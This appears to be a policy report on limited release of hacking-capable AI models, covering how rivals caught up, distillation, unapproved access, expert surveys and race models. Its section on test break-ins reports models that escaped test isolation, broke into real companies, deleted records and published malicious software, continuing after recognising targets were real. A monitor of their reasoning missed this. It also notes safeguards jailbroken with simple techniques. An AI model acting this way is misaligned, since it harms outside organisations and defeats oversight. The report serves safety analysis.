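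This arrangement relies heavily on the safeguards, because ordinary models' underlying abilities keep improving. In a test of rediscovering known flaws without help, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81% with its safeguards removed, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78%. If someone found a universal jailbreak for Opus 5.5, restricting Mythos 5.1 would offer little protection.

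The head start also ends when another developer releases a similar model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which means December 2026 at the earliest. In May, almost seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched, as far as it knew.

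## Harm that limited release does not reach

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time before other developers caught up. A rival nearly caught up within weeks. By then, unapproved people were already using the restricted model, and one of Anthropic's earlier models had broken into outside systems during a test. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August.

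### How long rivals took to catch up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it estimated that another company would release a model with similar hacking ability in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Test results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are a good check on that forecast because AISI gives successive models the same tests.

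One of AISI's tests, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test.

| Model | Available in 2026 | Access | Result |
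|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Chosen partners | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; a newer version, 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Public, with safeguards | Finished in 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open weights | Finished in 1 of 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October, with weights in November | Open weights | Similar to Claude Mythos 5 on three newer simulations |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview's first result but not the newer version's. Each had only ten attempts, so the difference between three and six successes on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combined about 15 tests. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the version partners received was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months,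 and that GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

Mythos Preview's lead was mostly in writing exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and Project Glasswing had greatly increased spending on looking for them. Attackers may therefore have had useful tools for finding flaws before the restriction began.

The public release of GPT-5.5 did not end the defenders' head start, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on that version and offered a less restricted one only to vetted defenders. That release matters less to criminals than the date when they can get a comparable model without working safeguards, and open weights are the most obvious source of one.

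### How far open-weight models trail

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was 4 months on tests of separate skills and almost 7 on simulated attacks, though AISI had fewer simulated attacks and considered them weaker evidence. The open models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

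Models that finish the same simulation can still differ in capability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did so in none.

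On 14 August, Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra time seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

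Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", less than four months after Anthropic had predicted they would take another 6 to 12 months. Other figures suggest that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was still behind. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's own score for the model, 54.4% on a test of exploit writing, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Barry of Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. If he was counting from its release in August, those models date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

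The clearest match for Claude Mythos 5 came in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level on AISI's new hacking simulations, which have stronger defences than the old ones. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that the model did not refuse any of the tests and that each successful attack cost about $42.

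On this evidence, defenders had about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of an open-weight equivalent, and about five months for Mythos 5. Seven months is close to the short end of Anthropic's original forecast. AISI says the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same since July, so developers who restrict a new model can probably expect a similar delay before an open-weight equivalent is released.

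### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that keeps its weights private still gives customers the model's answers, and a rival can use them to train a weaker model of its own, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

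Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) also reports that an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

There is little evidence about individual models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

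Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at writing exploits, as The Decoder suggested. If Moonshot trained it on answers from the public versions of American models, those models' safeguards would have blocked many of the answers that show how to write exploits. Restricting access to the versions without safeguards would therefore have delayed copying. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulations only a few months later, so any delay was short.

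If the US official is right, developers could lengthen the head start considerably by detecting accounts that collect answers in bulk. If distillation is only one of several factors, detecting those accounts would gain defenders less time, because Chinese developers could make much of the same progress through their own research.

### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

A small group used an outside contractor's systems to gain access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the group had been using the model ever since and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

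The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, so no known harm followed. A criminal group with the same access could have spent those two weeks looking for flaws to exploit, and would have had good reason to hide it. It is therefore hard to estimate from one known case how often unapproved people use restricted models.

Because Anthropic hosts Mythos Preview, it can shut out intruders once it knows about them, which Meta could not do after LLaMA leaked. But if each organisation with access had a 1% chance per year of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Project Glasswing had roughly 50 organisations before its expansion in June and roughly 200 after it.

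### Break-ins during tests

Developers test a model's hacking ability before deciding how widely to release it, and the tests themselves can cause harm. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving its own models. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September, after finding that its first search had missed some records.

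In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How the model or others responded |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Broke into outside systems | The model had tried and failed to abandon the task |
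| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company with the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records | The model continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | The software registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

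The first three incidents to be discovered involved 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a company that performs hundreds of thousands of runs should expect such a failure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model stopped only if those signs were unambiguous.

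Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution was outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is still high for models with this much hacking skill.

Other organisations had similar accidents. AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's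 AI* (2026).

A smaller first release could not have prevented these break-ins, because the victims were not users. The models were also more dangerous in testing than they would have been in public use, since Anthropic had left off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full ability. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

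The most direct remedy is to isolate the tests properly, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all four incidents. Live monitoring is a second defence, and Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in trials. But another type of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning described the surroundings as simulated.

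### Models kept inside the company

The internal research model in the third incident was about as capable as Mythos 5, and it broke into a real company although it had never had a public user. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

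Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outsiders cannot easily check the employees' judgement, but the incidents Anthropic disclosed support its point about internal models.

A model kept inside the company can still cause harm. Thieves can steal its weights, an employee or contractor can misuse it, and if the model acts recklessly, it can damage any system it can reach. Keeping it internal removes other risks, because criminals cannot buy access, competitors cannot collect its answers to train their own models, and the public cannot come to depend on it.

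Limited release shifts other risks from customers to the company. If staff use the model to write software, for example, its mistakes first affect the company's own systems and may later reach customers through other products. Fewer outsiders can look for such faults, which is a serious loss because a company's own checks can miss them. Anthropic's testing before release did not show how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave.

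When a developer keeps a more powerful model secret, defenders also don't get the head start that Project Glasswing's partners had. Defenders may first encounter the model's abilities when a rival publishes a similar one.

### What a delay of several months is worth

The strongest reply to these objections is that even a temporary restriction can be useful. If defenders eliminate 10% of the remaining danger each month, a seven-month delay gives them time to reduce it by 52%. At 1% a month, the reduction is only 7%.

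Some defenders used the time. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Volunteer maintainers gained less. They had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November.

Even a quick repair can come too late if users do not receive it promptly. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model used them to build working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

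Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preparation, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after they had spent about as much. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore need more than $1,000. Still, many programs release updates much more slowly than Firefox and Chrome, which do so every week. The researchers recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to release, which would preserve more of the benefit of finding a flaw early.

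It is still uncertain whether the delay prevented many attacks. A surge of serious flaw disclosures in October became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considered whether the dangers had begun to materialise, but thought the strain on emergency responders might show the system working as more people helped patch software. The number of disclosures is not enough to tell, because it rises both when defenders find flaws before attackers do and when attacks force defenders to respond.

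Delaying release by months helps most if defenders can install fixes before the likely attackers have a comparable model. A government may get one early by stealing the weights or training its own. Extra time before release reduces accidents during testing only if the developer uses it to isolate the tests and correct the model's behaviour. Otherwise, the model runs for longer without the safeguards that its public version would have.

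## What surveyed experts think, and what restricted access costs

Nobody has measured how much harm a staged AI launch prevents compared with a full one, so some researchers have asked experts to judge. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed survey. Of the 303 specialists approached, 76 (25%) replied. For each of four risks, they rated the effectiveness of 27 precautions that developers of large AI models might take, including "deploying powerful models in stages".

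The table shows how many respondents agreed, strongly or somewhat, that staging would effectively reduce each risk. The last two columns give the figures for two precautions that were more popular than staging.

| Risk | Staging | Rank of staging among 27 | Outside audits before launch | Advanced access for vetted outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% | 21st | 79% | 75% |
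| Damage to democratic processes | 51% | Joint 13th | 62% | 66% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 62% | 22nd | 87% | 82% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 58% | Joint 14th | 79% | 80% |

Most respondents supported staged release for every risk, but it ranked around the middle of the list at best. Its score was highest for weapons, yet its rank was lowest there because respondents rated almost every other measure even higher. That low rank is reasonable, because a small group of well-behaved early users is unlikely to reveal whether a model would help someone build a weapon, while an audit can test for this directly.

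Each respondent also chose the ten precautions they thought would work best together. Staging appeared in 41% of these lists, which put it joint tenth and only slightly above the 37% expected if everyone had chosen at random. About 17 of the 29 specialists in AI safety chose staging, compared with about 14 of the 47 other respondents.

Uuk and colleagues leave staging out of their eight recommended priority measures, but that doesn't mean the experts rejected it. All eight measures appeared in more than 40% of the lists and had more than 50% agreement for every risk, and staging narrowly passed both thresholds too.

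Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, about one in nine of the industry experts approached. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what people who run launches think. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for a figure near 50%.

### The experts' reasons, and an important assumption

Some respondents said they chose their ten measures because they preferred those that slow the arrival of powerful AI capabilities in society. Others wanted to act before risks escalate, or made a comparison with information security, where the aim is to limit the damage from an attack. These reasons all support staged release, though respondents gave them for their whole lists and not specifically for staging.

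Respondents objected mainly to precautions that a company carries out by itself. They doubted that these would work well without independent oversight, because companies have a conflict of interest. The same objection applies to staged release whenever the company chooses the testers, interprets the results and decides when to continue. Respondents also thought audits might miss risks that develop slowly, which are equally hard to see in a short preview. Several asked for A/B tests of models in active use, which would bring controlled rollouts to AI products.

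Only 1.7% of respondents considered staged release technically impossible, but Uuk and colleagues had told them to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. A voluntary preview is sometimes well executed, but it is not legally required and usually has no such regulator overseeing it. For example, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in 2025 that made the model flatter users, no regulator could require the company to listen to its own expert testers.

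The survey therefore estimates how well staging might work under good regulation. Several respondents complained about how much depended on these "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accept that the results may exaggerate the practical effect. They also warn that respondents who agreed that a measure would reduce a risk may not endorse it, because they may think its drawbacks are too great.

### Stronger support in an earlier survey

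An earlier survey found much more support. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 replied. About half of the respondents worked at such companies. Of the respondents, 92% agreed with staged deployment, including 49% who strongly agreed, and two people disagreed.

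Staging scored 1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2, slightly below the average of 1.39 for all 50 practices in the survey. Assessing risks before launch scored 1.90, and safety restrictions on how people use a model scored 1.80. Company staff gave staging almost the same score as everyone else. Schuett and colleagues suspect that staging got less support than safety restrictions because the survey's statement about it was too general and the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons.

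The two surveys asked different questions, so the fall from 92% in 2023 to between 51% and 62% in 2024 doesn't show that experts lost faith in staging. The 2023 survey asked whether companies should do it, and the 2024 survey asked whether it would effectively reduce a particular risk. An expert could answer yes to the first question and no to the second if staging were an easy precaution with a small effect. The respondents also differed, and the 2023 survey made it easy to approve of everything, with 85% agreeing with each practice on average.

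The 2023 respondents were more divided over some related practices that later caused trouble. About 14% disagreed that companies should treat a model update like a new model, and the same share disagreed that companies should avoid publishing the weights of unsafe models. Treating internal use of a model like an external release scored only 0.97.

### Newer surveys and the value of expert opinion

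More recent surveys cover the size of the risks and who should set the limits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in rounds and could revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes in five years would be at least 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the calculation is still a reason to treat the individual estimates cautiously.

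The experts also thought that practical interventions and sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks but not eliminate them. High estimates of danger strengthen the case for precautions in general, but they don't help a firm choose between a month-long preview and a month-long audit.

Expert rankings are a reasonable guide to which precautions to test first, because they can combine knowledge that no single dataset contains. A specialist in biological weapons knows which steps are hard for an amateur, and a company employee may know of failed launches that never became public. But expert opinion cannot replace the missing measurement of harm, and the opinions of 76 people who have read the same few papers are not independent.

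Surveys would be more useful if they asked experts for predictions that can be checked, instead of answers like "somewhat agree," which can't be proven wrong. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic forecast that a rival would match Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability in 6 to 18 months, and later test results showed how accurate the forecast was. Researchers could ask experts how many of ten known flaws a four-week preview with 10,000 users would reveal, then compare the answers with the results of real previews. This would provide an estimate of the chance of detecting a flaw during a preview, which largely determines how much staging helps.

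### Benefits that arrive later

Neither agreement score measures whether the harm prevented outweighs what people lose while they wait for access. Developers usually restrict a model because of one or two dangerous abilities, but the restriction can also delay access to all its other abilities. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than its predecessor at biology and healthcare as well as cybersecurity, but offered it only to a small group of vetted partners. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification programme.

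People waiting for access to a restricted model lose the difference between it and the best model they can already use. For most work, that difference shrank in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It stayed larger for biologists, because Fable 5 passed most biology requests to a weaker model.

Suppose a restricted model would be worth $100 million a month more to the people excluded than the models they already have. A six-month restriction would then cost them $600 million. If the restriction prevented 10% of the losses from attacks, those losses would have to exceed $6 billion for it to be worthwhile. If it prevented half, they would have to exceed $1.2 billion. No developer has published estimates of both the cost of restricting access and the losses prevented for a real launch.

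### Who gets the advantage

Early access also gives some organisations an advantage over others. A software company in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could find the flaws in its products months before a smaller competitor could use the same model. Even the June expansion added no members from most countries.

A small firm without access can still benefit from the programme by installing the fixes that large suppliers make. But the programme does not cover the firm's own code or software that is important in only one country.

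Governments can also influence who gets access. OpenAI needed US approval for each customer in its GPT-5.6 preview, and Anthropic's foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5 when the government suspended it. In the 2023 survey, company staff showed little enthusiasm even for notifying a government before launching a powerful model. They rated the idea 0.55, compared with 1.45 among academics, though there were so few respondents that the difference could be due to chance.

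### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Restricting access can also keep out people who would test the developer's claims. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology blog, complained that independent security researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and had to accept Anthropic's account of why it was too dangerous for them. The blog also said that no third party had published an evaluation, but Britain's AI Security Institute has since published several tests of the model. The broader complaint still has some force, because the institute is a government body with privileged access, and a researcher who doubts its results cannot repeat the tests.

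Even a public release can be hard to examine if the developer withholds part of the model's ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. When its safeguards flagged a request, a weaker model answered instead, and the article says even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

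Such substitutions distort the scores. If the stronger model would solve 80% of a set of tasks, the weaker one would solve 60%, and the weaker one handles a random 30% of them, the measured score is 74%. That is a fair score for the product people can use, but it understates what the stronger model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. Testers need to know which model handled each task to separate the stronger model's performance from the product's.

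*Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic at first degraded the model's performance on some AI research without telling the people affected. Dean W. Ball, a researcher and policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the policy so that the model either refused such requests or passed them to a weaker model, and told the user in both cases, which let researchers take the restriction into account.

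These complaints matter more because the experts surveyed in 2024 had more confidence in giving vetted outside researchers advanced access than in staged release, for all four risks. A limited release can include such researchers, which makes it much more likely to reveal problems than one limited to friendly customers.

### Reassurance from a quiet preview

A preview that finds nothing can do harm if the firm relies on it too much. Suppose a firm believes its product has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and a preview would reveal such a flaw 20% of the time. If the preview finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 26%. If the preview would reveal a flaw 95% of the time, the chance of a flaw would fall to about 2%. Outsiders could not tell the two previews apart, and a company could announce either as a successful test.

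A preview is most dangerous when it replaces a better precaution. If an outside audit would catch 60% of serious flaws and a preview only 20%, and the two work independently, a firm that does both will miss 32% of the flaws. A firm that skips the audit because the preview went well will miss 80%. A preview that finds no problems is even weaker evidence of safety if criminals save their most effective methods for the full release.

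### A neutral board to choose early users

An independent board could address some of these problems. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a review board to develop shared norms and coordinate researchers' access to large AI models and their data and code. The proposal doesn't cover releases to users for testing and feedback. A board that chose a product's early users would have a wider role, closer to the neutral third party that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had suggested a year earlier.

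Such a board could choose only some of the participants. In a preview with 1,000 places, for example, the firm could fill 800 and the board 200. The board could fill half of its places by lottery from applicants and give the rest to researchers known for breaking products. It could also publish its criteria and hear appeals from people it turned down. Critics would then have less reason to fear losing access to the next model over an unflattering report.

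The board could also include people whom companies tend to overlook. Experts in the 2026 Delphi study considered users and the general public broadly vulnerable to AI risks, and held developers and those who govern them mainly responsible. Some respondents to the 2024 survey wanted ethics committees with members from different regions, and public consultation before launches that might affect democracy.

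Choosing better testers would not by itself make a firm act on what they find. The board would also need the power to delay the next stage, or the firm would need to commit in advance to delaying it if the tests produced certain results. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments alone should set the thresholds at which a system needs further scrutiny or its developer should pause. That supports a board with several kinds of member, though it doesn't settle who would appoint them.

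Companies have also abandoned or ignored outside advisers. In 2019, Google closed an advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them. A release board that depended on one company's goodwill could also be closed or ignored, so it would need its own funding and a mandate that the company could not withdraw.

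Even a strong board would have to accept some drawbacks of restricted access. Vetting applicants takes time, and GPT-5.6's preview lasted only 13 days. To limit the risk of leaks, the board might also have to turn away some of the independent researchers it was meant to help. People without access would still wait for the benefits, though they would have a clearer explanation of why others came first.

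## Models of competition over release dates

A firm may believe that an early release stage would prevent harm and still skip it, because a rival could take its customers in the meantime. Game theorists study such choices with simplified models in which each firm's best move depends on what the others do. Most of these models are about how fast firms develop AI or how much they spend on safety. They apply to release dates if an early release stage is a safety measure that delays a firm.

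### Two firms sharing a market

Suppose two firms share a market worth 10. If both stage their launches, each gets 5. If only one skips the stages, it reaches most customers first and gets 8, and the other gets 2. A firm that skips the stages also pays an expected k in refunds, emergency repairs and other costs of incidents. The table shows what a firm earns.

| | Rival stages | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
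| Firm stages | 5 | 2 |
| Firm skips | 8 − k | 5 − k |

Skipping changes the firm's earnings from 5 to 8 − k if the rival stages, and from 2 to 5 − k if the rival skips. The gain is 3 − k either way. If k is between 0 and 3, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 5 − k. With k = 1, each earns 4 when both could have earned 5 by staging.

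If liability or lost reputation raises k above 3, both firms switch to staging. But k includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose skipping causes harm worth 6 on average, mostly to outsiders such as the targets of fraudulent emails. If the firm pays for a sixth of the harm, k is 1 and it skips. For it to stage, a court or regulator would have to make it pay for more than half.

Even full liability may not deter a firm from skipping. If the harm is only 2, a firm that pays for all of it still gains 1 by skipping, because it takes 3 from its rival. The example also leaves out what customers gain by getting the product sooner. If that benefit exceeds the harm, skipping could be better for society even though it is worse for both firms.

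### Racing to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a higher safety level makes a team less likely to win. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

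Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at:

s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, teams take every precaution. Adding competitors lowers s because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own project dangerous.

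The table applies the model's formulas to μ = 2 and e = 1, which means that teams consider losing as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its own safety to stay ahead. If the leader's capability is 0.3 above the runner-up's, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it takes every precaution.

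These results have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. More competitors can also reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best score always wins. They study states competing for a military technology, and add a parameter m for how decisive a small lead is. The chance that state i beats state j is:

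e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here k is each state's capability minus its safety level, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% if m is 10. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. The exception is when small leads are highly decisive. They probably are not in the market for AI products, where launching a month early seldom settles who wins for good.

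### When firms can hold back together

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust one another, they gain a lot if all are cautious, they lose a lot if all are careless, they lose little by being cautious when a rival is not, and they gain little by exploiting a cautious rival.

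Trust alone would not help in the two-firm example, because skipping gains 3 − k whatever the rival does. It can help when a firm's punishment depends on its sales. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), buyers may find out that a developer ignored safety precautions and refuse its product. Suppose a firm that skips has a 50% chance of losing all its sales, that those sales do not go to its rival, and that there are no other incident costs. If the rival stages, skipping yields 4 and staging yields 5. If the rival skips, skipping yields 2.5 and staging yields 2. Each firm does best by matching the other, so it should stage if it thinks the chance that its rival will stage is more than one in three.

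Repeated launches can also give firms a reason to keep staging their releases. In the original example with k = 1, suppose both firms stage until one skips, after which both skip for good. The first firm to skip gains 2 on that launch and loses 1 on every later one. It does better to keep staging if it values each future launch at least 67% as much as the one before. If its rival takes two launches to notice, this threshold rises to 82%.

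*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) develops this idea for two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Knowledge about AI safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

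If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace permanently. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable. Between these limits, either a permanent safe pace or constant racing is possible, depending on how each firm expects the other to respond. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example within this range, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never slows down earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing.

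This model fits a catastrophe better than an ordinary product failure. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may damage its developer, but it seldom threatens a rival's profits, so the rival has little selfish reason to slow down.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. When more firms take part, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

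In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too. But in the two-firm example, the same promise would give the rival 8 − k. A commitment therefore works only if a rival's best response to caution is to be more cautious itself, which competition for a fixed number of customers does not guarantee.

### Whether speed pays

In most race models, the first firm gets a larger reward. Askell and her co-authors list good reasons for this assumption. The first firm can win customers who find it costly to switch, and can secure scarce data, computing equipment and staff. But a later firm can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulations. According to some studies they cite, these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If skipping the stages raised a firm's share only from 5 to 6, any k above 1 would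 be enough to deter the firm from skipping them.

Race models also tend to treat safety as a delay. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe development is slower and more expensive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of rival countries, includes staged deployment among the precautions that slow progress. But an early stage can save time if it prevents a longer interruption. Suppose a stage takes one month, and without it the product has a 30% chance of being withdrawn for four months. A stage that always prevented the withdrawal would save 1.2 months on average. To save more time than it took, the stage would need more than about an 83% chance of preventing the withdrawal.

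*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice of a release date. An AI developer gives a new model to defenders and chooses how many weeks to keep it from attackers, weighing the defenders' gain against a loss for each week of delay. For Claude Mythos Preview, the calculated best delay is 24 weeks, which would reduce the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. The best delay is shorter when each week of delay causes a larger loss.

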